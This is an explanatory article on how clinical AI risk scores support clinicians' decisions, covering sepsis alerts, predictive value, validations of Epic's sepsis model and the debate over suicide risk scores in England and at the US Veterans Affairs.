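# Clinical AI as decision support: clinician override, patient opt-out and the limits of automated risk assessment

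## What does it mean for AI to support a clinical decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans and suggest diagnoses. Much of it now runs on artificial intelligence (AI), which here means models that learn patterns from large numbers of past cases. The American Medical Association, a national body of US physicians, has surveyed doctors about AI three times since 2023. According to its *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, more than 80 percent of physicians now report using AI in their work, double the share in 2023. That figure includes any professional use, so the share who use it for advice about patients is presumably lower.

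The opposite arrangement is autonomous AI, software whose output takes effect in a patient's care without a clinician reviewing the case. Some systems that screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, work this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial of one such system in 900 people, in which no specialist checked the images at the point of care. The system detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not.

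The line between decision support and autonomy is less sharp in a working hospital than on paper. It depends a good deal on what happens when nobody responds to the software and how hard it is to disagree with it.

### Three kinds of tool

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to experience an event within a stated time, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next twelve hours. Developers fit a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The hospital's software then automatically runs the same kinds of data about a current patient, such as age, pulse and blood results, through that model. The AMA's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018) describes an early example at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. One model there used insurance claims to predict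 a patient's risk of readmission before the patient arrived. Another updated the prediction every 15 minutes during the stay, using laboratory and clinical measurements. If the two conflicted before discharge, a set of rules produced by machine learning determined which prediction would inform the clinicians' decision.

Image readers mark or classify what appears in a scan, a slide or a live video. During a colonoscopy, for instance, the software analyses the camera's picture in real time and flags possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In breast screening, similar software helps radiologists read mammograms. In both cases the software marks a particular spot, and the clinician can check the result fairly easily by looking there.

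A large language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. A doctor can describe a case to it and ask what could explain it. Sánchez suspects that its output is harder to use well because it comes as a finished conclusion in confident prose, and checking that conclusion takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the case from scratch. This is a plausible reading of the trials so far, though none has tested it directly.

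Regulators also treat the three kinds of tool differently. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores themselves, outside regulation, while diagnostic AI in radiology falls under the rules for medical devices. The language models used in primary care are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator oversees.

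### Four degrees of influence

Any of these tools can influence a decision slightly or strongly. The table shows a hypothetical sepsis score in four roles.

| Degree of influence | What the software does | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Showing information | Displays a 9 percent risk of sepsis in the patient's record | Care goes on as before |
| Recommending | Displays a message advising blood cultures and antibiotics | Care goes on as before |
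| Setting a default | Fills in the order for cultures and antibiotics, which goes through unless the clinician cancels it | The patient gets the tests and the drugs |
| Acting alone | Places the order with no clinician reviewing the case | The patient gets the tests and the drugs |

The most important difference between these forms of support is what happens when a doctor ignores them. If a busy doctor ignores displayed information or a recommendation, the patient's care doesn't change. With a default order, treatment starts unless someone cancels it. If the doctor on duty never opens the order, it takes effect without review, and the tool was autonomous AI for that patient, even though the hospital can still call it decision support because a clinician has the power to cancel it.

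### One alert, from data to treatment

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and had surgery for a broken hip two days ago. At two in the morning a nurse records a temperature of 38.2°C and a pulse of 104, and the laboratory reports a raised white-cell count. The hospital's software uses these results to update its estimate of her risk of developing sepsis within the next twelve hours, which rises from 3 percent to 9 percent.

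The hospital chose 8 percent as its threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert or places a patient in a high-risk group. A lower threshold would catch more cases of sepsis but also cause more false alarms. Ruth's score is above the threshold, so the night doctor's screen shows an alert advising blood cultures and antibiotics. This is an interruptive alert, which means the doctor must respond before continuing to work.

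An alert like this estimates risk and does not diagnose sepsis. If the score is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match what happens, about 9 of every 100 patients with a score of 9 percent will develop sepsis. The doctor goes to the ward. Ruth is alert and her wound is clean, but she is in pain, which could explain the numbers, as could her recent surgery. The doctor could follow the software's advice in full or override it, which means acting against the advice or dismissing the alert. She could also follow part of it by sending the cultures, holding back the antibiotics and coming back in two hours.

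The clinician can override the system when the alert appears, when she writes the prescription, and the next day, when the culture results allow her to stop the drugs. She cannot intervene earlier, because she cannot change the threshold during her shift. If Ruth had scored 7 percent, there would have been no alert, although the clinician could still have used her own judgement and treated Ruth.

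Ruth's own opportunities come at different moments. The hospital could tell her at admission that software will monitor her record for signs of sepsis. If it offers an opt-out, meaning that AI is used unless the patient says no, she would need to hear about it then, because by two in the morning the software has already processed her data. At the bedside, the doctor could mention that an alert prompted the visit. Ruth can also decline the antibiotics, as she could any treatment, but that doesn't stop the hospital from scoring her.

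### How advice steers

Even if a hospital really does leave every decision to the clinician, the software can still change what she does. To some extent it has to, since a tool that never altered a decision would be a waste of money. The worry is influence that the clinician cannot see or cannot easily resist.

Clinical AI can influence a decision by leaving its uncertainty off the screen. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of software that classifies cells from bone marrow. For a borderline cell, the model might assign a probability of 52 percent to "plasma cell" and 48 percent to another type, but many systems report only the more likely label. The share of plasma cells helps determine whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a cancer that doctors treat with demanding chemotherapy. The pathologist still has full authority to disagree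 with the label but can't see that the model was almost evenly split, which would be the best reason to do so. Sánchez makes the related point that decision-support systems in general supply an interpretation that enters the clinician's thinking directly, whereas a laboratory analyser supplies a value for the clinician to interpret.

Alerts also redirect clinicians' attention. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and a secure messaging system notified the team. Doctors still decided whom to treat, but they began removing clots about 11 minutes sooner. However, a patient whose scan triggers no alert may wait longer for a second look.

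Even when an AI tool only gives advice, disagreeing with it can also take a doctor more work and carry more personal risk than agreeing. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may face a claim for delaying a cancer diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

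A clinician using such a tool can make two kinds of error with the same nodule. If it is a cyst and she orders the biopsy because of the flag, she has followed mistaken advice, which is a wrong acceptance. If it is cancer and she dismisses the flag, she has rejected correct advice, which is a wrong override. A policy that makes overriding easier will tend to reduce wrong acceptances and increase wrong overrides, unless clinicians can tell good advice from bad.

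Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, either by following it when it is wrong or by failing to act when it gives no warning. In one small study that Sánchez reports, breast-screening readers missed more cancers with AI than without it on images where the software had failed to flag the tumour. A doctor who accepts wrong advice is not necessarily showing automation bias, since even someone who weighs the advice carefully can be misled by it. Gitau expects the bias to be most dangerous where people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system carries authority, conditions that are common on night shifts.

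### Where the principle comes from

The AMA adopted its first policy on AI in 2018 and chose the term "augmented intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", partly because of what AI could do at the time. In the report behind the policy, the AMA argued that AI with the full range of human abilities did not exist, citing experts who had told a congressional hearing that it was decades away. It therefore saw the narrow tools that did exist as adding to a clinician's abilities. The association now puts more weight on what role AI should have. In June 2026 its policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, adopted the position that AI should serve as an assistive tool and not as an autonomous decision-maker, a rule that does not depend on how capable the software becomes.

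The 2018 policy launch also included an empirical claim from Jesse Ehrenfeld, then an AMA board member, that combining AI with a human clinician could outperform either alone. Whether it does seems to depend on the task. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Six written cases are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the result shows that the combination does not always perform best.

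On 28 June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first global report on AI in health, which set out six guiding principles. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, later published the guidance as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). Under the heading of autonomy, the guidance states that humans should "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". It suggests that this could involve people deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision, developers building tools that rank several options where appropriate instead of offering one, and clinicians being able to override the result.

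The guidance also extends autonomy to patients. It would make the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans part of informed consent, a patient's agreement to care after being told what matters to the choice. Patients who withhold consent should not lose access to essential services. To meet that standard, Ruth's hospital would have to do more than have a doctor review the alert before giving antibiotics. The guidance has no legal force, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Union also recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

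Computers were making diagnoses and prognoses long before AI attracted much notice, as ITU observes. The question of whether a formula should outrank a clinician is older still, and the early evidence counted against giving the clinician the last word. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on clinical and statistical prediction. He asked whether a fixed statistical rule gives better forecasts than an expert who weighs the information about a person in their head. About 20 comparisons existed by then. The review article *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) summarises his early conclusion that the literature strongly favoured the statistical method. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996, where he reported that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to come out the same way and pointed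 to a meta-analysis of 136 of them.

Meehl's result concerns prediction, which is only part of a treatment decision. A doctor could accept that the software estimates Ruth's risk better than she can and still be the right person to weigh that risk against the harms of the drug and what Ruth wants. The result does undermine the assumption that the doctor's override will make the estimate more accurate. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) sets out three conditions for the finding to apply: a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and predictions that are judged only on average. A sepsis score easily meets the first two, but the third is harder to accept at the bedside, where the doctor is treating a single patient.

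## What can a risk score say about one patient?

Ruth's doctor wants to know how likely it is that Ruth herself is developing sepsis. The doctor can't read that directly from the figures that hospitals and vendors usually publish about a score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the score flags beforehand. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged. Both measures group patients by outcome, and the doctor doesn't yet know Ruth's.

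The doctor has an alert in front of her, so she needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also on prevalence, meaning how common the event is among the patients the software scores:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

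The formula divides the true alarms by all alarms, true and false. The table shows the results for an invented score with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, in two groups of 10,000 patients.

| | 0.5% will have the event | 10% will have the event |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will have the event | 50 | 1,000 |
| True alarms (80% of them) | 40 | 800 |
| Patients who will not | 9,950 | 9,000 |
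| False alarms (10% of them) | 995 | 900 |
| All flagged patients | 1,035 | 1,700 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 47% |

Both columns describe the same software. When the event is rare, so many patients won't experience it that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. Suicide is even rarer in most groups of patients, which makes the problem worse.

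A hospital can improve the positive predictive value by raising the threshold, but the score will then miss more cases. Suppose that in the 0.5 percent group a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent and halves the sensitivity to 40 percent. The score now flags about 120 people, of whom 20 (17 percent) will have the event, and misses 30 others who will also have it.

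Sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients, so the formula needs the figures for the patient's own group. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used sepsis score at three hospitals around Boston. Alerts about patients over 69 were right 13.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for patients under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0 against 0.7 percent). The score's specificity was 99.2 percent in the younger group but only 67.8 percent in the older group, which means it flagged about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis.

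### What "20 percent" means

A risk score is calibrated when its percentages match how often the event happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) defines this as E[Y | f(X) = α] = α, where X is the recorded facts about a patient, f(X) is the model's prediction, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. E is an average over all the patients who receive the prediction α, so calibration is a property of a group's predictions. Ruth either will or will not develop sepsis, and no single outcome can prove a prediction of 20 percent right or wrong.

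Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A model that gave every patient the hospital's overall sepsis rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help clinicians. A useful score must also discriminate, meaning that it gives higher numbers to patients who will have the event than to those who won't.

A risk score and a doctor can give different estimates for the same patient and both be well calibrated. Suppose software gives each of 100 surgical patients a 20 percent risk of sepsis, and 20 of them develop it. The software has no data on how their wounds look, but a doctor examines them and finds that 25 patients have an inflamed wound. Of those 25, 14 develop sepsis, compared with 6 of the 75 with clean wounds. The score of 20 percent is correct for the whole group, but the doctor can correctly put the risk at 56 percent for a patient with an inflamed wound and 8 percent for one with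 a clean wound.

The best argument for letting a clinician depart from a score is that she can examine the patient and ask how he feels, and may know what happened in the last ten minutes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs and procedures. They suggest that a later version could also use free-text notes, where a colleague may have written that the patient seems confused or that an infection looks likely.

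Doctors can easily overcorrect, though. Ruth's doctor noticed that pain and recent surgery could explain her fast pulse. But if the model already includes surgery, its 9 percent estimate is based on past patients who also had fast pulses after operations, many of whom were presumably in pain too. Her pain is a reason to lower the estimate only if she has more of it than the typical patient with the same score.

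A risk score may not be a percentage. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested produces scores from 0 to 100, and they point out that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk. No more than half of the flagged patients turned out to have sepsis at any threshold.

### The same score in another hospital

That model comes from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software. Epic developed it on data from three health-care organisations and released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which was not one of the three.

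Their study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients, and only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, was 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the study, misreads the AUROC as a detection rate. It calls the model "63% effective" at early detection, against 77 to 83 percent in the developer's figures, but the model detected 33 percent of cases.

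The move to a new hospital explains only part of the gap. The Michigan team attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health-policy institute (IHPI). The type of hospital also matters. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other conditions of very sick patients.

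The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses a different kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, and the new one was better in all four. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, its positive predictive value per hospital stay was 13 to 26 percent, against 7 to 14 percent for the old one. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

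| Study | Version and setting | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version, Michigan | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, retrained locally, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, retrained locally, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
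| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, not retrained, Tufts | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies chose different thresholds and the 2021 study defined sepsis differently from the others. Still, the AUROC has risen a lot since 2021, but the positive predictive value has not risen nearly as much. Sepsis occurred in only about 3 percent of stays in the three recent studies, and when a condition is that rare, false positives can make up a large share of even a good model's alerts.

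The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases still differs between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it intended, or face far more alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score.

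The table counts each hospital stay once, by whether the score crossed the threshold before sepsis began or, in patients without sepsis, at any point in the stay. For patients who developed sepsis, the Tufts study looked only at the eight hours beforehand. Ruth's doctor, however, is asking about the next twelve hours. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a prediction, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. With a twelve-hour window, the four health systems in the 2026 study would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

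### When the target stands in for something else

A model can accurately predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained the model to predict health-care costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more.

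The model predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But in the United States less is spent on Black patients' care than on that of equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

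The researchers found this problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed it. An override would also have helped little, because a nurse working through a list of enrolled patients never sees the people who were wrongly left off it.

Sepsis scores have a milder form of the problem, because no single test shows whether or when a patient has sepsis. Most recent models use a research definition called Sepsis-3, which combines signs of organ failure with orders for cultures and antibiotics. In the survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and marked when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient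 met the definition. At Mass General Brigham, the model's alerts came a median of 3.4 hours before patients met it. The two figures come from different patients, but they suggest that an alert can count as early in a validation study and still come after a good doctor would have started antibiotics.

The number of cases also depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The corresponding positive predictive values were 11.4, 5.9 and 6.8 percent.

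### Learning from care already given

Hospital records describe what doctors have done as well as what is wrong with patients. The first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A patient on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but mainly because a doctor already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds nothing.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from this. They took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and moved the cut-off for the predictions they counted earlier and earlier:

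| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of these stays, so before doctors had begun to act, an alert from the model was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 85 percent of sepsis cases, which means the bottom row describes the situation where an alert could have made the most difference. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes.

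The second version largely avoids this problem. In the four health systems, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis). Dutta and colleagues likewise conclude that performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a separate measure of precision improved.

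In the four-system study, the model was already sending live alerts. Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that leads a doctor to order them can help make a patient count as a confirmed case. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, though sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced. The tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts don't have this problem because clinicians there could not see the scores.

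### Predictions that make themselves come true

The danger is greater when a prediction of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

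To see what happens to the model's measured performance, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the centre used to treat them all.

| | Everyone treated | Only patients with predicted survival above 50% treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

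Twenty more people have died within six months, yet the model's AUROC has risen because the gap between the two groups has widened, making survivors easier to tell apart from the rest. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that things were going well.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak of the numbers. If the treatment helps both groups, and the hospital moves from treating everyone to treating only those with a good prognosis, the AUROC will stay the same or rise while the excluded group does worse. If the hospital used to treat no one, the same new rule also raises the AUROC but does good, because some patients now get a treatment that works.

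The reverse can happen when a score directs treatment to high-risk patients. If doctors give effective preventive drugs to the people with the highest scores, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the model's predictions look like false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain poor results like those from Michigan in 2021. That is possible, but the later finding that the model tested there relied on care already under way suggests a weakness in the model itself.

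A calibration check would have caught the radiotherapy problem, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for a group in which only 20 percent now survive. But calibration would shift just as much after a change that saved lives. The same paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A decision-support tool that works should therefore lose some of its calibration, which is awkward for regulators who plan to monitor predictive performance after approval.

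The proofs assume a simple world in which one yes-or-no feature separates the patients and doctors always follow the rule. They show that the harm is possible and could go unnoticed, but not how often it occurs. The conditions for it exist, since doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model ruled out everyone with a predicted survival below 10 percent, including stem-cell transplant patients, nobody would notice when better machines made the treatment worthwhile for them.

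A patient's death can't settle whether a pessimistic score was right. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues that a prediction can fulfil itself by changing only how an outcome comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same in the records as that of a patient who could have lived. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Clinicians who override a pessimistic score therefore produce some of the only evidence that could show it to be wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to only some clinicians and compares the two groups' patient outcomes.

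### Compared with a doctor's unaided judgement

Most of these problems affect clinicians too. A doctor who suspects a rare disease is usually wrong, as an alert would be, because so few patients have it. Her experience comes from particular hospitals, and if she stops treating patients who look hopeless, she will rarely learn which of them could have recovered. The score is therefore best compared with what she would do without it.

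Scores often do well on that comparison. In 2000, Grove and colleagues published the full meta-analysis of 136 studies that Meehl had cited, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent.

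In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) review a sepsis algorithm that its developers trained and tested on 5,317 patients at a hospital in Singapore. It predicted sepsis twelve hours ahead with an AUROC of up to 0.94. Compared with physicians, it increased early detection by 32 percent and reduced false positives by up to 17 percent. These results come from past records at one hospital, the same kind of evidence that made the first Epic model look good. The algorithm also used 114,602 clinical notes, so some of its advantage came from what doctors had already observed and written down, though it apparently combined those observations better than they did.

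A score with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. At Tufts, 14.5 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 1.5 percent of unflagged patients, a nearly tenfold difference in risk. Whether that is enough depends on what staff are expected to do when they get an alert. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above H ÷ (H + B), where B is the benefit of acting on a true case and H is the harm of acting on a false alarm. If a nurse's visit to a patient with early sepsis does 30 times as much good as a wasted visit does harm, the visit is worthwhile at any risk above about 3 percent. If antibiotics do only four times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one, the risk has to be above 20 percent.

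Those ratios are invented, but the results from Mass General Brigham support the same conclusion. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit from the model only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. An alert with a 10 percent chance of being right is a good reason to go and see Ruth, but a weak reason to start treating her before anyone has seen her.

Meehl himself accepted that a person should sometimes overrule the formula. His example was a man who goes to the cinema every week, as a formula correctly predicts, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula that week. The case is clear because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect on the outcome is obvious. A pus-filled wound that nobody has yet recorded comes close to being as clear a case. A doctor's feeling that the patient looks well may be worth something,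 but the doctor has no comparable way of knowing how much weight to give it.

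## Should a suicide risk score decide who gets care?

Public bodies disagree about using risk scores in suicide prevention. Under English guidelines, clinicians should not use them to predict who will die by suicide or to decide who gets treatment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, uses a score every month to choose which patients its staff should contact.

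### What the English guidelines rule out

*Self-harm* (2022), a clinical guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), covers people of any age who have deliberately poisoned or injured themselves. Under the guideline, clinicians should not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Nor should they sort patients into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. The wording is broad enough that it presumably covers software as well as paper questionnaires. NICE last reviewed the guideline in August 2024 and changed only its presentation.

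The guideline committee gave two main reasons. It judged that the tools cannot accurately predict self-harm or suicide, so using them to control access to treatment could lead to more self-harm and distress. It also objected that risk categories make a person's risk look fixed, although it changes.

NICE recommends a psychosocial assessment instead of a score. It should happen as early as possible after the self-harm, without waiting for medical treatment to finish. A mental health professional talks with the person about why it happened, what could make it more or less likely to happen again, and what help they need. The committee found evidence that this kind of specialist assessment reduces repeated self-harm over the following 12 months.

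NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this approach to all mental health practitioners in England. It calls sorting patients into fixed risk categories "unacceptable" and replaces it with a "safety formulation", a short account of the patient's difficulties that clinician and patient write together. The guidance gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels he is a burden. He is close to his brother and finds exercise helpful. Jamil and his clinician can use these facts to plan what to do in a crisis and who to call, which they couldn't do with a label of "medium risk".

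NICE's guideline is not mandatory, but NHS England expects every NHS-funded service to adopt its guidance. It also wants hospitals to remove risk categories from their electronic records. Removing them is a stricter safeguard than letting clinicians override a score, because clinicians would no longer have a score. Coroners can write a formal report when they find that a failure to follow the guidance creates a risk of future deaths.

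### The evidence on accuracy

NHS England concludes that prediction tools and risk categories don't work, and it relies heavily on one statistic. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as "low" or "no" risk at their last contact.

The statistic is alarming, but a rating can contain real information even when most suicides occur among patients rated low risk. Suppose staff rate 95 percent of patients as low risk, and 80 percent of suicides occur among them. The other 5 percent then account for 20 percent of suicides, so their risk is nearly five times that of the low-risk group. A low rating would still be a very bad reason to send anyone home. The statistic also counts against clinicians' judgement, since staff assigned the ratings behind it, with or without a checklist.

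*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It combines the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Cohort studies follow a whole group of patients and record who has the event, while case-control studies compare people already known to have had it with people who haven't.

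| Outcome and type of study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 82% | 91% | 16% |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die. The case-control studies had much higher sensitivity, but Spittal and colleagues warn that this design tends to exaggerate accuracy. Researchers often include as many cases as controls, which can make the positive predictive value in a study extremely high. The 16 percent in the table is the value recalculated with a realistic rate of self-harm.

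The models did no better than the older questionnaires, whose poor accuracy was one of the reasons for the guidelines. *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asks training organisations to follow NICE, puts the positive predictive value of suicide risk tools at under 5 percent and concludes that they are "wrong over 95% of the time". This misreads the figure, which applies only to the people a tool flags. Most people are not flagged, and the tool is right about nearly all of them.

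Accuracy also depends on whom the model scores and over what period. According to Spittal and colleagues, a fairly good model would have a one-year positive predictive value of 0.1 percent for suicide in the general population, and 66 percent for repeated self-harm among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves. However, clinicians mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks, when far fewer people will have harmed themselves again, so the predictive value will be lower.

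Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton, who co-wrote the review, also did research on which NHS England based its guidance, so the review and the guidance are not fully independent. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticise NICE for drawing definitive conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. The 2025 meta-analysis supplies much of the missing evidence and supports NICE's view of the scores' accuracy, but it doesn't show that clinicians predict any better without a score.

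Clinicians in England still have to make such predictions. NICE recommends aftercare within 48 hours for people with "ongoing safety concerns", partly because services may not have the staff to see everyone that quickly. NHS England suggests that practitioners tell colleagues "I'm very concerned about their safety today" instead of calling someone high risk. The statement is more specific and easier to revise, but it is still a judgement about who is in most danger and affects who is seen first.

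### How the VA uses its score

The VA launched its programme, REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), nationally in 2017. McCarthy, one of the VA researchers behind it, describes a model with 61 predictors, including diagnoses, drugs, use of health care and earlier suicide attempts. Every month the software scores everyone who has received VA care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1 percent at each of 141 facilities. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that the software flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021.

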